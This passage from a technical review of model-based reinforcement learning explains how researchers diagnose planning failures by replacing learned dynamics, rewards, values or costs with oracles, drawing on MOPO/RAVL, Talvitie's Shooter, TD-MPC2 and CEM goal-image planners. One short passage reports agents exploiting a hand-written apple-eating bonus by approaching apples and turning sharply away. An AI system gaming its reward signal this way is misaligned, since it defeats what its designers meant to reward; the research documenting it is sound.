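The swap on the benchmark datasets is less clean, because it changes two things. True dynamics have no uncertainty, so the penalty drops to zero along with the model error. On the Walker2d medium-expert dataset, three of the four possible combinations are available:

| Dynamics | With penalty | Without penalty |
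|---|---|---|
| Learned | Score of 115.2 | Poor score, exploding values |
| True | Not tested | Score of 7.7 |

Training fails without the penalty whether the dynamics are learned or true. The collapse under true dynamics therefore seems to come from losing the penalty, not from the dynamics being accurate. A direct test would combine true dynamics with a penalty calculated from the learned model.

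Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties worked for a reason their designers did not intend. A model is usually most uncertain far from its data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so the penalty discourages the agent from going there. The evidence for this overlap is moderate, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between one such penalty and the uncertainty of the value estimates on three datasets.

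RAVL addresses the values themselves by training several Q-functions, usually ten, and using the lowest estimate as the target. Their estimates differ most in states they weren't trained on, so the lowest estimate there tends to be conservative. Chang and colleagues used a similar remedy for the overestimated values that search exploits at decision time.

RAVL is also a better test of how much model error lowers scores, because it does not depend on the penalty. Its average score was 93.8 with learned dynamics and 96.0 with true dynamics, though Sims and colleagues retuned one setting for the true dynamics. On these benchmarks, then, the usual explanation greatly overstates how much model error contributes to failure. Sims and colleagues note that the models for these tasks are already very accurate, and that both problems could occur together in harder environments.

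The argument applies less directly to ordinary MBPO, which keeps collecting real data. If it overestimates the value of a state just beyond the data it has collected, the policy can visit that state, and the new data can correct the estimate. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not measure whether such states contributed to the shortfall that remained with a perfect model.

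## Replacing the reward predictor and the value function

Sims and colleagues changed only the values at edge-of-reach states, replacing them with correct ones, so their result is easy to interpret. Swapping in a simulator is less selective because it usually corrects both transitions and rewards while leaving the old values in place. To test rewards and values separately, an experimenter has to decide what the correct reward or value is, which is harder than deciding what the correct transition is.

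### Scoring the real state or the imagined one

Suppose a robot plans to put a cup on a shelf. Its transition model predicts that the cup will end up there, but in reality the cup will fall. The true reward is 1 point for a cup on the shelf and 0 for a cup on the floor, while the learned reward predictor gives 0.9 and 0.2. The predicted reward for the plan depends on which function does the scoring and which state it scores:

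| State scored | Learned reward predictor | True reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined (cup on the shelf) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Real (cup on the floor) | 0.2 | 0 |

The original agent predicts a reward of 0.9, but the real reward is 0. Applying the true reward function to the imagined state corrects only the reward predictor's error, and here it moves the prediction further from 0. Applying it to the real state also corrects the transition model's error. An experimenter who reports using "true rewards" could mean either method.

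*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates the two errors in a bound. If $z$ is the true internal state and $\hat z$ the imagined one, then

$$|\hat R(\hat z) - R(z)| \le L\,\|\hat z - z\| + \epsilon_R$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the reward predictor's own error, and $L$ limits how fast its output can change with the state. Over a whole plan, the predictor's error adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the error caused by wrong states can grow with the square of that number. The bound is least useful where rewards change abruptly, because $L$ is then very large.

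For agents like MuZero, the true reward function cannot score an imagined state, because the state is encoded in a learned hidden representation that the function cannot take as input. The experimenter can instead run the same actions in the simulator and use the rewards it returns, while still giving the value function the imagined state. If the model predicts images, the true reward function can score them, but an image may show something that could never happen.

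### An exact reward function on impossible screens

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this problem in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets, with a penalty of 1 point per shot. A hit to the middle of a target earns 20 points, a hit elsewhere on the target earns 10, and the two kinds of hit produce explosions of different shapes. The transition model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous screen. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, the model predicts a malformed explosion that never occurs in the real game.

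The rules don't define a reward for a malformed explosion, so a reward function could give it any value and still be perfectly accurate on every real screen. Suppose the exact function checks for the two proper explosions and returns 0 for anything else. If a bullet takes four steps to arrive and the discount is 0.9, the true value of a shot at the bullseye is $-1 + 0.9^4 \times 20 = 12.1$ points. But if the model predicts a malformed explosion, a planner using the exact function scores the shot at −1 and never fires.

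Talvitie's remedy is to train the reward predictor on screens that the model generates. Training runs the same actions in the model and in the game, then pairs each generated screen with the reward the game gave at that step. The predictor then learns to predict 20 points when it sees this model's malformed explosion.

A bound on the error in the predicted return supports the idea. Let $s_t$ be the real state after $t-1$ actions and $z_t$ the imagined one. Then the average error over $T$ steps is at most

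$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big]$$

Talvitie calls this sum the hallucinated reward error. It has no term for wrong states, so a model can predict the wrong screens and still be good for planning if the predicted rewards are correct. The more familiar bound adds the predictor's error on real states to a penalty for every wrongly predicted state, as if each one meant losing the largest possible reward. Talvitie proves that the hallucinated reward error is never larger than that sum. The proof requires a deterministic environment and action sequences chosen without looking at the state, such as random ones.

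The experiments compared the exact reward function, one learned from real screens and one learned from the model's screens. The planner tried each action followed by 50 random continuations of 20 steps. Each result is an average over 50 trials. The table covers agents whose transition model had also trained on its own outputs.

| Version of Shooter | Exact rewards | Learned from real screens | Learned from the model's screens |
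|---|---|---|---|
| Patch large enough for perfect predictions | Slightly below a perfect model | Better than exact rewards | About as good as a perfect model |
| Bullseyes move in a way the model cannot follow | Fairly good | Better than exact rewards | Best of the three |
| Patch too small | Failed | Poor | About as good as a perfect model |

When the transition model had trained only on real screens, the agents failed in the last two versions. With moving bullseyes, however, the agent still did better than random play if its reward predictor had trained on the model's screens.

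The swap in the corridor with the overlong step failed because a component left unchanged received unfamiliar inputs, but in Shooter the oracle itself receives them. So if performance drops after exact rewards are installed, we can't conclude that the agent's old reward predictor was more accurate about the game. It may only have been more tolerant of the model's mistakes, as the predictor learned from real screens apparently was by luck. A looser hand-written rule that accepted any explosion-like shape might also have done well, but Talvitie did not test one.

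The remedy produces the kind of reward predictor that failed in the corridor once the dynamics were correct. Talvitie also notes that training the transition model and the reward predictor in turn may not find the best pair, since a less accurate transition model could allow more accurate reward predictions.

A low average reward error is weak evidence that an agent will plan well. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, the search-based agent in Chang and colleagues' study, on a running task. Reward error ranged only from 0.028 to 0.091, even though the return of the largest model, which had the highest error, collapsed to 0.9. That model's error in predicting observable parts of the state was about ten times that of the better models. A low average can also hide a few serious mistakes, since *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) finds that return errors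 in Atari cluster when rewards arrive or the game ends.

### Inspecting the plans an agent rejected

A full swap is sometimes unnecessary because the planner has already computed much of the evidence. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a 3D arena while avoiding hazards such as a cliff edge. Paid workers explored the arena for 160 hours to collect data for the transition model, which predicts future images. Workers then watched generated videos and drew a curve rating each moment, and the reward predictor was trained on 700 of these sketches. To act, the agent imagines 128 random sequences of 100 steps, picks the one with the highest predicted return and carries out its first 50 steps before planning again. In the arena with the cliff, the agent ate two of the three apples on average.

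Rahtz and colleagues used two methods to find out why an agent had failed. In one, they loaded the situation where it went wrong into the learned model and used a keyboard to move through its simulation of the arena, watching a graph of the predicted reward. If an agent had stopped short of an apple, they could see whether the simulated image became incoherent on the way or the predicted reward failed to rise.

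The other method was to look at the imagined sequences the planner had rejected. In one episode an apple was in view, but the agent turned round and went the other way. One of the rejected sequences went to the apple, but it got a low score because the reward predictor had not responded to the apple.

This rules out a search failure for that decision, because the planner had considered a suitable plan. The failure was in the scoring, and the inspection found it without an oracle or retraining. But the inspection does not show whether the rejected plan would have worked in the real arena, or how many of the missed apples had the same cause. A person could also score all 128 saved sequences by hand. If the plan to reach the apple then ranked first, the reward error was enough to change the decision. Running that plan would show whether it succeeds.

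The reward predictor isn't always the original cause of a missing reward response. In other episodes, apples faded in and out of the imagined images, and the predicted reward fluctuated with them. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor images caused most of the reward errors. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they told workers to treat an apple as absent if they weren't sure about it, for example when it was partly transparent. A predictor that learned this rule would ignore a real apple whenever the transition model rendered it badly. Talvitie's method would instead have labelled the same image with the reward that the real arena gave.

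A hand-written bonus caused further failures. The agent received 100 when the predicted reward rose to 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 within 15 steps, a pattern meant to show that it had eaten an apple. Some agents triggered the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. Standard tests of the reward predictor did little to help anticipate such problems. Its error on held-out sketches correlated poorly with the agent's performance, partly because the sketched videos did not cover the situations that the agent later reached.

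### Three kinds of true value

A state has one true reward for each action, but its true value depends on who is going to act from there. An experimenter can choose among three oracles:

| Oracle | Return from this state if | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | Every later action is the best possible | Solve a small environment exactly, or search a simulator as deeply as possible |
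| Value of the current policy | The learned policy chooses every action | Run the policy from this state many times in the simulator and average the returns |
| Value of the searching agent | The agent searches before every action | Do the same, with the full search at every step |

In a large environment, a deep search gives only a lower bound on the optimal value, because a better plan may exist. The other two estimates are noisy. If returns have a standard deviation of 50, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 5.

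Estimating the value of the searching agent takes far more computation. With the settings in the TD-MPC2 studies below, the planner evaluates 512 three-step sequences in each of six rounds, which takes about 9,200 model predictions per move. Estimating the value of a single state from a hundred episodes of 1,000 moves would take over 900 million predictions. These values also go out of date once they are installed, because the search then chooses different actions and the values still describe the agent before the swap.

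The optimal value can hide a bad transition model, even though it is the most tempting oracle to use. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with an exit five moves away in each direction. The left exit gives 10 points, the right exit gives 8, and reaching either ends the game. With a discount of 0.9, going left is worth $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56$ and going right is worth 5.25. The agent's model predicts the first move correctly in both directions, but wrongly places a wall further down the left corridor. Its value function has never been trained on this maze and returns 0 everywhere.

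| Transition model | Values | Choice with one-step lookahead | Choice with five-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Tie | Right |
| Learned | Optimal | Left | Right |
| True | Learned | Tie | Left |
| True | Optimal | Left | Left |

With optimal values, one step of lookahead is enough. The first square on the left is worth 7.29, so the agent goes left without needing the faulty prediction. An experimenter who saw only this result would conclude that the value function was at fault and the model was not. With five steps of lookahead, the model predicts that the agent will still be stuck at the wall, where the discounted value is $0.9^5 \times 7.29 = 4.30$, so the agent goes right. The swap should therefore use the agent's original search depth, and it is more informative when run with both the learned and the true transitions.

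Replacing the learned value function with the true value of the current policy is a narrower test. If that policy turns round in the left corridor and heads for the right exit, the first square on the left is worth only $0.9^5 \times 8 = 4.72$ under it. One-step lookahead with this correct value gives 4.25 for going left, so the agent still goes right. This oracle shows whether the value function has learned what it was trained to predict, but not how much a better policy would help.

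True values may also fail to help when the search is weak. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads onwards and the rest lead to a dead end. A planner that draws 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if the sequences are three actions long, but only about one chance in ten million if they are ten actions long. The longer search almost always fails even with perfect transitions and values, although looking one step ahead with the same values would succeed. If swapping in true values doesn't help, the experimenter therefore can't rule out the value function as a cause of failure without also checking the search.

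### Values of actions that are missing from the data

Full value swaps are rare because of the computation they need, but two studies used a simulator to find where value errors arise. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, looked at agents that learn from stored experience. Such an agent updates its Q-function towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ and $s'$ come from a stored transition but $a'$ is what the current policy would do in $s'$. An older policy collected the data, so the agent may never have tried $a'$ there. As with edge-of-reach states, nothing in the data then corrects $Q(s',a')$.

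They tested this on a simulated dog learning to walk, using a model-free agent with several standard protections against overestimating values. They held out 5% of the transitions during training and measured how well the Q-function satisfied the update rule on them. They then reset the simulator to the same states, let the current policy choose the action, and measured the error on the resulting transition. The error was higher on the held-out data than on the training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. Ordinary overfitting would explain the first gap but not the second. Overestimation also grew when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per real step instead of one.

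This test uses true transitions and rewards, but the learned Q-function still supplies the value of the next state. It shows where the Q-function is inconsistent with the environment. It does not measure how far the Q-function's estimates are from the true return, which would require running the policy to the end of the episode.

MAD-TD uses a learned model to correct its value estimates. In each training batch, it replaces 5% of the stored transitions with imagined ones that start from the same states but take the current policy's action. This closed the gap between held-out and current actions and removed the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, extra updates stalled or harmed agents trained without the imagined data, but performance improved or held steady when it was included. The agents in this comparison did not search when they acted, so better search cannot explain the difference.

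Two controls help explain the benefit. When the imagined transitions used random actions, performance fell almost to the level of the agent trained without them, so the gain came from covering the right actions, not from having more data. Shrinking the model's network steadily lowered performance, so the accuracy of its predictions also mattered. Voelcker and colleagues argue that a model can be more reliable than a Q-function on untried actions because training keeps pushing the policy toward actions that the Q-function overrates, while the model's errors are independent of that process.

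The study is also relevant to Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's finding that resetting the policy and Q-function rescued MBPO on some tasks. Resets barely helped MAD-TD, while a competing method without imagined data needed them. Inaccurate value estimates for untried actions may therefore cause some of what looks like a network losing its ability to learn. However, the competing method differs in other ways, and Voelcker and colleagues accept that networks may lose this ability in other settings. They measured the value errors with the simulator but corrected them with a learned model, so the results do not show how much more the agents would gain from perfect corrections.

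### A value function for a policy that does not act

In TD-MPC2, search makes the mismatch worse. As in MR.Q with search added, the planner acts but the value function evaluates a separate policy network. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared the estimated value at the start of an episode with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone. These are averages over three training runs:

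| Task | Number of controls | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Lin and colleagues use a small graph of states to explain why the error persists. Good planning can keep an agent from the experience that would correct its value function. A planner that looks one step ahead takes the best route from its usual start, so it never visits an end state whose value is too high. From a different start, the same error makes it choose the wrong route. An agent that followed its values without planning would have gone to the overvalued state, received less reward than it predicted and corrected the estimate.

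Lin and colleagues also derive a bound on the performance gap between planner and policy, which depends on the gap at the previous round of training. At their discount of 0.99 and horizon of three steps, the bound allows the gap to grow 66-fold in each round, so it cannot predict the size of the error, and they call it quite loose. But it implies that errors build up faster with a shorter horizon. In the humanoid running task, the error with a one-step horizon grew almost linearly for 2 million steps. With a three-step horizon, it rose faster at first and then slowed.

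The percentages depend on the choice of oracle. Suppose the policy network earns 10 points alone, the planner earns 100, and the value function estimates 226. The estimate is 2,160% too high for the policy network but only 126% too high for the planner, which chooses the agent's actions. Chang and colleagues found that values can be too high for the planner as well, so the choice of oracle does not fully explain the overestimation.

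The repair adds one term to the policy network's training that discourages actions the planner would have been unlikely to take. The value function then evaluates fewer unfamiliar actions. Overestimation fell sharply in all four tasks. Average performance more than doubled on 13 humanoid tasks but rose only slightly on seven dog and simpler humanoid tasks. A version whose policy merely copied the planner did almost as well in the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it, which suggests that staying close to familiar actions matters more than the exact form of the repair.

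These results are consistent with the view that value errors limited TD-MPC2's performance, but they do not isolate the effect of those errors. The policy network also proposes some of the action sequences the planner considers, so the same change improves the search. Replacing the value estimates in a trained TD-MPC2 agent with simulated returns, while keeping its policy and model frozen, would separate the two effects.

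### Replies and newer repairs

In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain the same mismatch differently. On hard tasks such as making a dog run, TD-MPC2's planner performed well but its policy network performed poorly. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the policy's value would therefore understate the reward the planner could obtain from a given state. Their agent, BMPC, trains the policy to imitate the planner, so the value function evaluates a policy closer to the planner that chooses the agent's actions.

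In a later test, *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's value function to evaluate BMPC's stronger policy on the running dog. When trained without a planner, the value function greatly underestimated the returns and gave nearly the same value to every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, but the values were still too low. These underestimates are compatible with Lin and colleagues' overestimates because the sign of the error can depend on which policy is being evaluated. In the example above, an estimate of 226 is far too high for a policy that earns 10 but too low for one that earns 300.

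Each repair has a weakness, according to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026). Keeping the policy close to the planner's stored actions ties it to old decisions, which may slow later learning. BMPC refreshes those decisions by replanning, but the agent may never have carried out the new actions, so the model and value function are again unreliable. EfficientTDMPC also replans, with an optional penalty on plans whose predicted returns are uncertain.

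In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) kept Lin and colleagues' repair and added three more. They included several real rewards in the value targets instead of one, made the planner penalize final states on which several value functions disagree, and trained the policy to imitate the planner more closely in episodes that went well. They did not change the design of the transition model or the planner's optimization procedure. The average score rose from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task, but it fell on 5 of the 13 humanoid tasks.

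The hurdles results include four versions that form a small factorial, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| Value targets | Without the other two repairs | With both |
|---|---|---|
| One real reward | 199 ± 13 | 530 ± 275 |
| Several real rewards | 288 ± 116 | 466 ± 200 |

The longer targets raised the score by 89 points on their own but lowered it by 64 when the other repairs were present, an interaction of −153. With so few seeds, the interaction's standard error is about 208, so the longer targets may not conflict with the other repairs. On the balancing task, removing the longer targets lowered the average from 387 to 186, more than removing either of the other repairs did. However, the full agent's scores on that task had a standard deviation of 255.

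## Planners that aim at a goal image: prediction, scoring or search

Some planners have no reward predictor or value function, only a goal image, such as a picture of a T-shaped block in its target position. They encode the current image and the goal image as latent states, then search, usually with the cross-entropy method (CEM), for an action sequence whose predicted final state is close to the goal state.

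The distance to the goal serves as the cost of a plan. For a sequence $a$ of $H$ steps, a typical cost is

$$c(a) = \|\hat z_H(a) - z_g\|^2$$

where $\hat z_H(a)$ is the predicted final state and $z_g$ is the encoded goal. A plan can fail because the model predicted the wrong final state, because the distance is a poor guide even between correct states, or because the search never tried a good plan. Wrong predictions and a poor distance can both make a bad plan look better than a good one, which is a scoring failure. If the cost would have preferred a good plan that the search never tried, the failure is a search failure.

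### Perfect predictions with the same search

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced the transition model of such a planner with the simulator. They kept the encoder, the cost and the search budget of 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. In Two-Room, the agent has to reach a goal through a doorway, and in OGBench-Cube it pushes a block to a target. Each success rate covers 600 episodes:

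| Task | Success, learned model | Success, simulator | Failures with the simulator | Failures with no successful candidate in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 87 | 86 |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 139 | 127 |

The small drop on Two-Room is within the noise. On the cube task, perfect predictions removed nearly a third of the failures. Gao and colleagues logged the candidate plans twice per episode, and in almost all the remaining failures neither set contained one that reached the goal. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck. In support, they report that starting the search from a similar demonstration, with the learned model and the original cost unchanged, raised success to 98.2% on Two-Room and 88.3% on the cube task.

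The logs are weaker evidence than they seem. In sets with any successful plans, about 93–95% of the plans succeeded, so the sets probably come from late in the search, after CEM had narrowed its proposals. A late set can lack a good plan because CEM never drew one, or because CEM drew one early and the cost ranked it too low to keep. Gao and colleagues report that the cost ranked a successful plan first in 95.6% of the cube sets that contained one, but a random pick from those sets would have succeeded almost as often.

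They also prove that a search can fail however good the model is. Suppose the successful plans form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ somewhere in an $m$-dimensional unit cube, and the cost reveals only whether a plan is inside it. If the ball's centre is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, the chance of finding a successful plan with $n$ trials and a final choice is at most

$$(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m$$

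where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With 10 dimensions, a radius of 0.1 and 9,000 trials, the chance is about two in a million. Real planners usually have an easier task, because a distance also shows which failed plans came closer.

Gao and colleagues limit their claim to two tasks, one way of connecting the simulator, one cost function and one search budget. In separate runs with the learned model, doubling the number of search rounds barely changed the scores, but they did not vary the number of candidates per round. They left out Push-T, the block task described above, because restoring the simulator's state did not properly restore the contacts between objects. A workaround changed the physics so much that the ordinary planner's success rate fell from 94% to 30%.

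### Scoring a plan that is known to work

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found a way to test whether the cost function would have led the planner to choose a good plan if the search had tried it. They took 30 steps from a demonstration, replayed the actions in the simulator and used the last image as the goal. They knew that these actions solved the task, but the planner did not see them.

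When the planner failed, they calculated the cost of the known solution $\bar a$ with the planner's own model and compared it with the costs of the candidates $\mathcal C$ that CEM had evaluated. The failure counts as a search failure if

$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a \in \mathcal C} c(a)$$

and otherwise as a scoring failure.

They first checked this rule by running candidates in the simulator. On 64 Push-T tasks, they executed 900 of the 9,000 candidates that CEM had evaluated for each task. Choosing the best-scored of the 900 solved 44 tasks, and a perfect choice would have solved 47. Better ranking could have fixed only 3 of the 20 failures. In the other 17, the known solution scored better than all 900 candidates, so the rule matched the execution results in every case.

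The main tests used DINO-WM, which predicts features from a pretrained image encoder, and a second world model in three of the four environments. The second was JEPA-WM, a similar design, except in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, where it was V-JEPA-2-AC. In Wall, the agent has to find a door. The table shows how many failures were search failures:

| Environment | DINO-WM | Second model |
|---|---|---|
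| Push-T | 29 of 34 | 23 of 28 |
| Wall | 19 of 25 | Not tested |
| Meta-World | 0 of 67 | 0 of 85 |
| RoboCasa | 0 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

A scoring failure could still come from either the predictions or the distance. To separate them on Meta-World, Jia and colleagues executed the plans, encoded the resulting images and recalculated the cost. They measured how often a randomly chosen successful plan had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.94 with the real outcomes and 0.54 with DINO-WM's predictions. The distance was therefore usable, and the predictions caused the failure.

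CEM had selected some of those plans for their low predicted costs, which makes the predictions look worse than they would on ordinary plans. But predicted costs also worked poorly for choosing among 30 demonstrations that CEM had not altered. Choosing by predicted cost solved 50% of the tasks with DINO-WM and 52% with JEPA-WM, compared with 45% for a random choice and 80% for choosing by the cost of the real outcomes.

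### How prediction errors change the type of failure

Jia and colleagues explain the contrast by writing the planner's cost as the cost of the real outcome plus an error:

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

An error that is the same for every candidate does not change which one the planner chooses, and *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) found that most of the error in its predicted states was common to all actions. Let $\sigma$ be the scale of the error that varies between candidates. If the errors average zero and are independent of the real costs, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of $N$ has a real cost that exceeds the lowest real cost by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average.

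Suppose the search tries 9,000 bad plans, each with a real cost of 5, and misses a solution with a real cost of 2. If the errors in predicted cost are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of the 9,000 will be nearly $4\sigma$ below zero. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the best-looking bad plan has a predicted cost of about 3.8. The solution would have a lower predicted cost, so this is a search failure. With $\sigma = 1$, the best-looking bad plan has a predicted cost of about 1.1, which is probably below the solution's, so this is a scoring failure. In that case, the planner would probably have chosen a bad plan even if the search had tried the solution.

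The mathematics assumes a fixed set of candidates, while CEM uses the costs from one round to choose the candidates for the next. Jia and colleagues therefore treated the error model as a source of predictions and tested them with several remedies. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| Planner | Push-T, DINO-WM (of 96) | Push-T, JEPA-WM (of 96) | Meta-World, DINO-WM (of 112) | Meta-World, JEPA-WM (of 112) |
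|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CEM | 62 | 68 | 45 | 27 |
| Four times as many candidates | 70 | 70 | 43 | 34 |
| Demonstrations added to the final candidates | 78 | 82 | 45 | 26 |
| Search started from demonstrations | 80 | 79 | 88 | 72 |

On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but those reductions barely correlated with changes in the real cost. On Push-T, the correlations were 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. JEPA-WM's extra successes on Meta-World could easily be chance.

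Adding demonstrations to the final candidates is a more direct test because it leaves the search unchanged and uses the cost to choose among them. On Push-T, this repaired 30 failures, all of them search failures, and none of the 10 scoring failures. On Meta-World, a demonstration was chosen only once across both models.

Starting the search from demonstrations helped in both environments, even though the Meta-World failures were all scoring failures. Jia and colleagues explain that the search stayed near the demonstrated actions, where low predicted cost was associated with success. Since this remedy can help even when scoring is at fault, an improvement from it is poor evidence of a search failure and gives less support to Gao and colleagues' diagnosis.

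When the model's choices are unreliable, ignoring the model can work better. On 168 new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues executed the average of the 30 most similar demonstrations and solved 127. When the model chose one of those 30 instead, DINO-WM solved 84 and JEPA-WM solved 87. Averaging solved only 13 when the retrieval step didn't include where the robot's hand should end up. It also did badly when the path had to be precise. On 64 Wall tasks, averaging solved 3, while a search that started from demonstrations solved 59.

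### Damaging only the transition model

Meta-World and Push-T differ in many ways besides the accuracy of the predictions. Jia and colleagues therefore kept Push-T, its goals and the search unchanged and stored the transition model's numbers at lower precision. They labelled the failures on 32 tasks and tested the remedies on 96 new ones:

| Precision | Scoring failures, DINO-WM | Scoring failures, JEPA-WM | Solved from demonstration start, DINO-WM | Solved from demonstration start, JEPA-WM |
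|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% | 44 | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The percentages are shares of all failures, and some rest on very few tasks. For example, JEPA-WM's drop from 33% to 0% reflects just two scoring failures. The overall change is still clear, and only the damaged model can have caused it. Averaging the demonstrations does not use the model, so it solved 53 of the new tasks at every precision. That was fewer than the demonstration start solved at full precision but many more than it solved at 3 bits.

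Before running the new tasks, Jia and colleagues fixed a rule that chose between the two remedies by comparing the share of tasks lost to scoring failures with the share that averaging failed to solve. Across all ten settings, choosing by this rule solved 678 of 960 tasks, while always averaging solved 530 and always starting from demonstrations solved 517. However, comparing success rates on the first 32 tasks would have led to the same choices, so the labels helped to explain the choice of remedy but did not improve it.

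A more distant goal can also change the type of failure. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to 60 steps, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, compared with 1 of 19 for JEPA-WM. This was only a development test on 32 tasks.

### Using an oracle and a known solution together

Gao and colleagues' logs don't show whether the cost function would have kept a good plan. Scoring a known solution would show this with one extra model evaluation per failure, without running every candidate in the simulator. It could therefore diagnose failures on Push-T, where Gao and colleagues could not get a valid oracle result.

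However, the known solution cannot show how many more tasks the agent would solve with correct predictions. Each failure gets a single label, even if the planner has two faults. The planner seems to have two faults on the cube task, where the simulator raised success by 10.6 points but the planner still failed nearly a quarter of the time. The Meta-World labels also do not show whether CEM would find the solutions if the predictions were correct, because Jia and colleagues applied the correct cost only to plans they already had and did not run a new search with it.

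A label also depends on which solution the experimenter knows. Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with other successful plans, and the labels rarely changed. On Meta-World, 49 of 50 stayed the same. On Wall, they compared the known path only with CEM's final candidates, so an earlier candidate could have scored even better.

The two tests cannot always be combined. In a deterministic simulator, a known solution that reproduces the goal image exactly has a distance of zero from it, and no other plan can have a lower distance. Every failure would then count as a search failure unless the failed plan also had a distance of zero. But the distance measure could have misled the search. For example, if the goal is just behind a wall, walking up to the wall may look better than heading for a faraway door, even though going through the door leads to the lowest distance. Trying more candidates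 might solve the problem, but so might a distance measure that took the wall into account.

### Replacing the distance

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) tried that second remedy on Two-Room with LeWorldModel, the design Gao and colleagues also used. Singh kept the encoder, transition model and search the same. With the ordinary latent distance, the agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

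The latent distance stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart and fell slightly beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could look like progress. Singh tested two replacements. One read positions from the latent states with a linear probe and measured the distance between them. The other was a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images. With goals 100 steps away, the probe raised success to 88% and the step estimate to 98%.

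The step estimate did better even though it was less accurate about physical distance. For positions equally far apart, it was 24% higher when the wall was between them, while the original latent distance was 4% lower.

On weights released by LeWorldModel's developers, the order reversed. Planning with the original cost reached 14% of the distant goals, compared with 70% for the position probe and 34% for the step estimate. That transition model was less accurate, and the step estimate had made much larger errors on predicted states than on encoded ones. Singh had already retrained the step estimate on both kinds of state, which only partly fixed the problem. The best cost therefore depends on the transition model. The results cover one environment and one training run per model.

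Gao and colleagues kept the latent distance when they swapped in a simulator, so some of their Two-Room failures may come from the same fault. This is more likely for distant goals, because Singh's replacements made little difference at 25 steps.

Even the true distance to the goal can be a poor way to score plans if the plans are too short to reach it. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the transition model with the simulator on 16 Meta-World tasks and scored plans by the real distance of the hand and objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would have helped very little.

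A good plan may need to move the hand away from the target first to get a proper grip, which looks like a mistake if the plan ends before the object moves. With the learned model and a distant goal, replanning after every step gave 30% success. Planning thirty steps ahead raised this to 52%, or to 47% with the same computation as the shorter plans. Using subgoals five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run, gave 76%. The known-solution test could not have diagnosed these failures without changing the task, because no five-step plan reaches the goal. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing goals within the planner's reach.

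Performance can also depend on when the planner measures the distance. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang (2026) studied planners that carry out only the first part of each plan. Scoring the state at the end of that part, instead of at the end of the whole plan, repaired performance on Push-T and Two-Room. On a harder navigation task where the distance was misleading, planning with the best latent cost succeeded 26.5% of the time, while a planner with intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

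### Measuring the loss in a fixed set of plans

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates prediction errors from faults in the distance without running a new search. It saves 128 candidates from CEM's final round, executes them all and measures how far each one ends from completing the task. Let $q_j$ be that error for the planner's choice, $q_{k^*}$ for the plan with the lowest cost on real outcomes, and $q_m$ for the best plan in the set. Then

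$$q_j - q_m = (q_j - q_{k^*}) + (q_{k^*} - q_m)$$

The term $(q_j - q_{k^*})$ measures the loss from wrong predictions, and $(q_{k^*} - q_m)$ the loss from the distance. If the three plans end 9, 4 and 3 cm from the target, wrong predictions account for 5 cm of the loss and the distance for 1 cm. The prediction term can be negative, because a wrong prediction may lead the planner to a better plan than the correct cost would have chosen.

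This calculation leaves out the 3 cm by which even the best candidate misses the target. A better search might remove some of that error, but the saved plans cannot show how much. According to Jia and colleagues, a 2026 workshop paper by Haoran Li does measure how much decision quality is lost to search, as well as to prediction and distance, and finds that the largest source of loss changes with the setting.

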